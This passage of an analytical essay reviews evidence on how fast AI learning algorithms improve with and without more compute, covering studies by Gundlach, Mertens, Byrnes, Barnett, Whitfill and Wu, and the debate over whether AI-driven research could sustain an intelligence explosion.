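Other evidence suggests that the estimated scale-dependent share is too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts was well above twofold: 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grew with compute, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had assumed it was constant.

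Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought also calculated that if training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute grew. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the change to Transformers, so a developer who already had Transformers and a fixed amount of compute would have seen much less progress.

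Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, are more optimistic about progress without more hardware. They sorted well-known innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large training runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any size. From published results, they estimated 20- to 50-fold gains for the Transformer and 7- to 11-fold gains for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. Two compute-independent innovations gave gains of only about 1.7-fold each. The most valuable innovations needed scale, but Sanderson and colleagues argue that compute-independent progress could continue even if the supply of computing power stopped growing.

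The experiment used two sizes of a GPT-2-style model, each trained for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

| Change | Their classification | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, a way of rescaling signals | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Representing position by rotation | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these, with faster attention software | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
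| Sharing memory between parts of the attention mechanism | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Letting each token look at only some earlier tokens | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results support the paper's argument less well than it suggests. The combined gain from the independent changes fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so it did depend on scale. The figures for the dependent changes in the larger model are also doubtful, because both versions ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which is inconsistent with a gain below 1. Two small models, stopped long before they had finished learning, are also weak evidence about runs a million times larger.

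### What separated the best models from the rest

Another way to compare the value of compute and algorithms is to look at models that companies have actually released. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this formula:

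ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term represents progress shared by all developers, the developer term represents a company's own methods, and the remainder is what is particular to one model. The left side, the log-odds of the score, rises by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute.

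The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2 percent, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent.

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Factors particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than all of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues conclude that it explains 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier.

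Among all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in a little over a year and a half, or roughly 3.5 times a year. Efficiency also differed between developers, with Microsoft getting about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer. Even within one company, some models could be 41 times as efficient as others. Better methods therefore greatly reduced the compute needed for a moderately good model, but did much less to produce the best one.

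The frontier result depends on outside guesses of how much compute companies used for their proprietary models. The guess for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the published estimate for the largest training runs of 2025. If the true figure were 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in line with that estimate, compute would still account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points under the same formula. Mertens and colleagues also got similar results without the guesses. However, they left out models that reason at length before answering, which have produced much of the recent progress.

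Their formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If a method helps more in large runs, the formula counts some of its benefit as coming from compute. But they found no significant change over time in how much each tenfold increase in compute improved the score. This fits the view that the big improvement in scaling came with the Transformer, years before their data begins.

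### Data, distillation and one-time fixes

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the popular estimates of a steady exponential rate are misleading. He guesses that the learning algorithm itself has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, apart from the change to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. He attributes much of the remaining progress to other sources:

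- Companies pay experts to write training material, and use strong models to generate more of it.
- Distillation lets small models inherit abilities from ever better large ones. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason why running a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper.
- Engineers make better use of each generation of chips. These gains have a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100 percent of a chip.
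- New designs made long contexts practical. Byrnes considers this very important but doesn't know how to measure it.

He also suspects double counting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' capacity, then buys more chips, and communication delays cut this to 40 percent. If its engineers restore the 60 percent, they might call it a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider who also counted all the new chips as extra compute would count the same improvement twice.

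Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, which in 2026 could be trained to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 had cost about $43,000. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might come from factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

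Patel and Han later measured the contribution of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models with many combinations of published methods and public text collections from different years, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. Improving both together gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two.

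This supports Byrnes, at least for small models, and agrees with Beren Millidge's earlier argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. It may also help explain Microsoft's high efficiency, since Millidge cites the company's Phi models as an example of what generated training text can do. But the advantage of careful selection may not last in large runs. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything. They add that many design improvements were valuable because they made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and that their small experiments couldn't show this.

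Several readers disputed Byrnes's account. One, in a comment they said was mostly written by an AI model, noted that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations, while recent open models use dozens. Muon, a newer rule for adjusting weights, roughly doubles efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that such innovations came after 2023, when the period the team was trying to explain ended. Others argued that training models to reason should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model with this training can match a larger one without it. Ho's review estimates that gain at about tenfold on some tests.

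The same critic compared three families of models. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute that Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, needed to reach the same score on a test of common sense. None of them used distillation, so the critic attributed the difference to better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Because both the data and the methods differed, the comparison can't show which caused the difference. It is also odd evidence for steady progress, since the oldest model needed the least compute.

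The critic's evidence on engineering was stronger. Large training runs used about 30 percent of their chips' capacity in 2019 and between 38 and 55 percent in 2024 and 2025, so better use of the chips can explain less than a factor of two. Byrnes accepted this and revised his article. He says he has never trained a language model, and some of his figures are guesses. His main claim is better supported than the individual numbers, because the speedrun and Patel and Han's experiments also showed slow improvement in small models.

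### What this means for a child-like learner

A developmental learner could not use all of these gains. Developers can select and clean text, but a learner that explores has to gather much of its experience itself. Distillation requires a teacher that already has the ability being taught, and no machine yet has a child's abilities. That leaves progress in the learning algorithm, which was among the slowest sources of improvement in these measurements.

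On the most pessimistic assumption about today's methods, training a system that learns the way children develop might take 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. If hardware stopped improving, better algorithms would have to reduce the compute needed by that whole factor.

| Yearly gain | Source of the rate | Years to gain a factor of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
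| 1.24 | Patel and Han's result for model designs alone | 35 |
| 1.6 | The speedrun | 16 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 7 |
| 10 | Ho's later best guess | 3 |

The faster rates come from years when training runs were growing about fourfold a year, and some of the progress depended on that growth. A laboratory with fixed hardware should expect progress closer to the slower rates, unless somebody makes a discovery as important as the Transformer.

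Such a discovery would probably matter more than decades of small improvements, but one example can't show how often such discoveries occur, or that the next one would need huge computers. Most of the Transformer's value appeared only with scale, but according to the fitted curves it was already six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a modern AI chip performs in about a second.

These measurements also concern compute, not sample efficiency, and mostly assume plenty of fresh text. The gains from better training methods in Slowrun and on infant video came in small models, which suggests that some improvements in sample efficiency don't need much scale.

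Sometimes a compute-equivalent gain doesn't exist. Gundlach and colleagues note that if an old algorithm stops improving before it reaches the required level, no amount of compute would let it match the new one. The simulated ant is an example, since it only got worse with further training. If today's algorithms would also stop improving before they reach a child's abilities, we can't use yearly efficiency gains to estimate how far away the solution is.

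Byrnes is interested in language models mainly as evidence about how a new kind of algorithm would improve after its discovery. He thinks the small gains since the Transformer support the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The alternative view is that they go on finding improvements for thousands of person-years, and that these add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need little compute, which would make experiments fast and let researchers perfect it quickly. But he calls the comparison with language models weak evidence, and it is weaker still if the new algorithm needs large runs.

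Forethought points out that if each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, past rates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide, because the set available at 10^32 FLOP could be much richer or much poorer than the one available at 10^27. A human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can.

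## The compute needed to find better learning algorithms

Finding a good learning algorithm may take far more compute than running it, because most ideas in machine learning fail and researchers can rarely tell which will without trying them.

### From an idea to a finished model

A new method usually goes through four stages:

1. A researcher has an idea, such as a different rule for adjusting a network's weights.
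2. The researcher tries it on a small network.
3. If it helps, the researcher repeats the test on larger networks to see whether the improvement lasts.
4. A developer adopts it for a full training run, which may cost too much to repeat if the method fails.

Each stage takes more compute than the one before, so the small test has to eliminate most of the bad ideas. It can also eliminate good ones. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its value wasn't obvious. It became important once models had grown.

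Experimental compute is compute used to test ideas, rather than for final training runs or serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a company used nine times the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run in this way, that would be enough for about 7,000 twenty-year childhoods at Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. The largest companies could therefore run a big search for a child-like learner, but they would have to give up most of their other research.

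### What 36 innovations took

The best data on how much compute single discoveries take come from Peter Barnett of MIRI, who wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting access to chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had used in their main training. For each one, he added up the compute for all the models trained in the original paper and noted the speed of the hardware. Some examples:

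| Innovation | Total compute | Speed of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| The Transformer | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling signals | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s |
| FlashAttention, a faster program for the attention calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
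| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory over many chips | negligible | 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

ZeRO is one of nine innovations that took almost no computation to test. They mostly do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check the result, but some needed many chips at once.

Barnett then found that about half of the 36 would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half with only eight H100 chips. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat all the experiments in the Transformer paper in about an hour and a half.

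The total computation used to develop an algorithmic innovation grew 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a significant amount, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If this growth continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Some of the growth may reflect what researchers could afford rather than what they needed.

Barnett's sample leaves out a lot:

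- He counted only published experiments, not failed attempts or early exploration.
- He usually counted only the first paper on a method, although later tests at a larger scale often take much more compute.
- Closed models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic may contain innovations that took more compute to develop.
- He excluded post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.
- Some papers did not report enough detail for an estimate.

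His totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because people with less hardware would probably run smaller tests and stop the bad ones sooner. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could have produced much more or much less than half of the progress.

Failed attempts alone would not make the least compute-intensive discoveries require much compute. If the Transformer's inventors had tried fifty designs that each took as much compute as the Transformer, they would have used 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or about three days on eight H100s. For an innovation that takes 10^24 FLOP per attempt, fifty attempts would use 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-4's training.

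Josephson, who took part in Sanderson and colleagues' study of scale-dependent gains, concludes that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Barnett's figure for the Transformer contradicts the claim about development, because its inventors needed very little compute. That was enough to show that it translated better than older networks, and the large runs that revealed the rest of its advantage came later.

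A test of that size would reveal little about a child-like learner, whose faults may take years to appear. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a child's brain does as much computation in about eleven hours as all the experiments in the Transformer paper used. Running a twenty-year childhood on eight H100s would take two and a half years at Carlsmith's figure, or three months at Byrnes's upper bound.

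### A hundred times the researchers, the same computers

More or better researchers might make up for a shortage of experiments. They could choose ideas more carefully, design smaller tests and get more out of each result. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to research, the function is:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

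- F is the effective amount of research.
- K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do the work. Both equal 1 today.
- γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher.

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can keep raising research output even if compute stays fixed. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and with fixed compute, output can't rise above a certain limit however much labour is added. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

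Suppose research labour rises 100-fold, perhaps because a company runs many AI researchers, while experimental compute stays the same. Let γ be 0.5 and σ be 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. Then

F = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100) = 1/0.505 ≈ 1.98

A hundred times the labour does not quite double the effective amount of research. Other values of σ give very different results:

| σ | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
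|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

A well-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in American manufacturing is 0.7. If computers and researchers were similarly substitutable in AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up the research less than sixfold without more computers.

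Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that factories are a good guide. Economists usually estimate σ from cases in which the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, not thousands. Their data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making workers smarter or faster. Manufacturers also can't test a new process at a thousandth of full size, as AI researchers often can. Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would matter little until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

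He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many tests of equally capable models on its existing chips. Sceptics answer that only tests close to the size of the largest models count, and that the compute these need does not fall as the largest models grow. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer tests of that size. Josephson thinks the sceptics' objection overlooks how large a "small" test has become. Leading laboratories now run small tests on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many of the improvements that depend on scale.

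A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that the formula treats compute and labour in the same way, so with a σ of 0.7 it also caps how much extra compute can speed up research. Absurdly, the formula implies that if today's AI companies had only a man with an abacus to run their experiments, replacing him with modern chips would make research only a few times faster. The formula gives sensible answers only if we already know whether research today is limited more by compute or by people, and nobody has good measurements of that.

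For child-like learners, σ may be lower than for language models, because smaller tests and early stopping save little compute when faults appear late.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They collected figures on wages, staff numbers, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. They estimated σ from the size of that response and got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

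They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train its models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements.

The two estimates differ because the price of the second input fell in one version and rose in the other. In both, wages became a smaller share of spending. In the first version, the second input is a unit of compute, which became cheaper, so the falling wage share suggests that companies replaced labour with compute. In the second, it is a near-frontier experiment, whose price rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which implies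 that they couldn't do without them.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the second equation, which pushes the estimate of σ towards zero whatever its true value.

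The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. Values above 1 indicate substitutes and values below 1 indicate complements, so the new estimate falls just within the range for complements.

Whitfill and Ho argued that more statistics of this kind would add little. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, looked at the returns to research, r, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research inputs double once. If AI systems did all the research and r stayed above 1, each improvement would lead to a larger one. They estimated r from OpenAI's growth, using yearly growth rates on a natural logarithmic scale: 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. Compute got two thirds of the weight because it made up about two thirds of research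 spending:

r = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This assumes that compute and labour grow together. If compute is fixed and σ is 1, only labour's one-third share counts, so r falls to about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also made estimates based on counts of published papers, which were mostly above 1 before this correction, but all their central estimates fell below 1 after it.

Cunningham and colleagues have little confidence in any of these numbers. For example, the calculation leaves out the research from universities and other companies that OpenAI builds on. They would rather give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare what they discover. They also want to test whether algorithms that win in small runs keep winning in large ones. The second experiment is difficult because a test at the largest scale takes as much compute as the largest training runs. As an easier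 first step, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

### What laboratories report about AI researchers

AI systems already do some of this research. Cunningham and colleagues collected what the companies had reported by the middle of 2026:

- In April, Anthropic published a staff survey in which its engineers put the productivity gain from using Claude at roughly fourfold.
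- Anthropic also compared human researchers with its models at making research decisions. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

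These are the companies' measures of their own products, and outsiders can't check most of them. Lines of code measure volume, not discoveries, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, though this was also their own estimate. In the companies' tests, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems.

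AI systems that do research run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a company with fixed hardware can only run more of these systems by taking compute away from experiments. This trade-off doesn't arise in the 100-fold example above, where the extra labour is assumed to come with its own computers.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI systems help to find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI systems, progress might keep accelerating without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would happen. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

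- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- The second quantity is how much research effort increases when AI systems become more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.
- The third is how much capability increases when algorithms become more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index.

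The second quantity is the least certain, so the calculation solves for it. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that range, it rose by about 9 percent per point, and if it rose twofold, by about 4 percent. Both are below the threshold, which would have taken roughly a tenfold gain to reach.

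This result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses for all of training, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent per point, which the 9 percent estimate would exceed. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

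METR has more direct evidence that the effect is still weak. It had AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derived a similar threshold. In Burtsev's model, more compute speeds up progress but doesn't by itself make each improvement lead to a larger one. That depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Any acceleration ends when researchers run out of improvements to the current approach, and restarting it takes a major new idea. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers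 but leaves shortages of experimental compute to later work.

A developmental learner might need the kind of idea that these feedback loops are worst at producing. AI agents improve most quickly on tasks where a computer can check the result at once, such as speeding up a training program. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that such agents will keep making narrow improvements without finding the breakthroughs that would let a model learn efficiently in new surroundings. But they also say that an agent trying to raise a benchmark score might come across an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning during use.

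The hardware researchers have may also affect which algorithms they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past algorithms worked best at large scale partly because companies expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. With fixed hardware, people or AI systems might look for algorithms that get more out of small runs. DeepSeek had limited access to the best chips and trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million hours on faster chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. But Josephson notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale.

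### An algorithm that fits on a gaming card

In 2025, Byrnes described a scenario in which language models never become able to run large projects without human help, and a small group instead finds an algorithm that works like the human cortex. On his low estimate of the brain's computation, one consumer gaming card would be enough even to train a human-level system from scratch. The training would take about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022.

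Byrnes thinks people who work with toy models and publish their results openly are the most likely to find a brain-like learning algorithm. In his view, it would look unimportant for a long time because it would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess, whereas a language model becomes useful early by imitating human writing. It would attract little money until it could do something language models can't. From then on, he expects that going far beyond human ability would take between zero and thirty person-years of research and no more than two calendar years.

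Byrnes argues that at least one powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. The obvious objection is that someone would already have found it, given how much money it would make. His main reply is that the cortex learns language, science and business with one basic design, yet neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works, and none of their simulations can do what it does. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with a huge potential for profit, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. Its proof might turn out to be short, since many elegant proofs took a long time to find.

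This reply shows that something remains to be found, but not that it is simple or needs little compute. Some readers of Byrnes's essay think today's networks already do roughly what the cortex does, and that what they lack is found in other parts of the brain. One pointed out that several newer network designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests most of the gains come from scale. Another answered that these designs may all share the same basic flaw.

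A related objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that progress would be gradual. Developers could use extra size, speed and copies to compensate for an unfinished algorithm's weaknesses, so it would become useful well before it was complete. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the algorithm back for years after it began to look impressive, and he can't think what would. The length of each trial might. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take one gaming card more than six years. Byrnes expects training to take about two weeks, which would require about 165 cards and an algorithm that can learn from many experiences at once.

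One reader gave a different reason why nobody has found the algorithm yet, and it puts more of the blame on hardware. In 2025, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth on that reader's estimate, cost about $200,000. Until recently, few groups could have afforded even one such run, let alone the many attempts that a search might need. At that price, a search would cost:

| Compute per trial | 1 trial | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
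|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (a thousandth of GPT-4's training) | $13,000 | $1.3 million | $130 million |
| 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP (twenty years at 10^14 FLOP/s) | $42,000 | $4.2 million | $420 million |
| 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP (twenty years at 10^15 FLOP/s) | $420,000 | $42 million | $4.2 billion |

If Byrnes is right about both the compute and the number of full trials, a small company could pay for the search today. At Carlsmith's figure, most university groups could not afford even a hundred trials. The reader expected the price per run to fall to about $30,000 by 2030, which would bring a hundred trials down to about $6 million.
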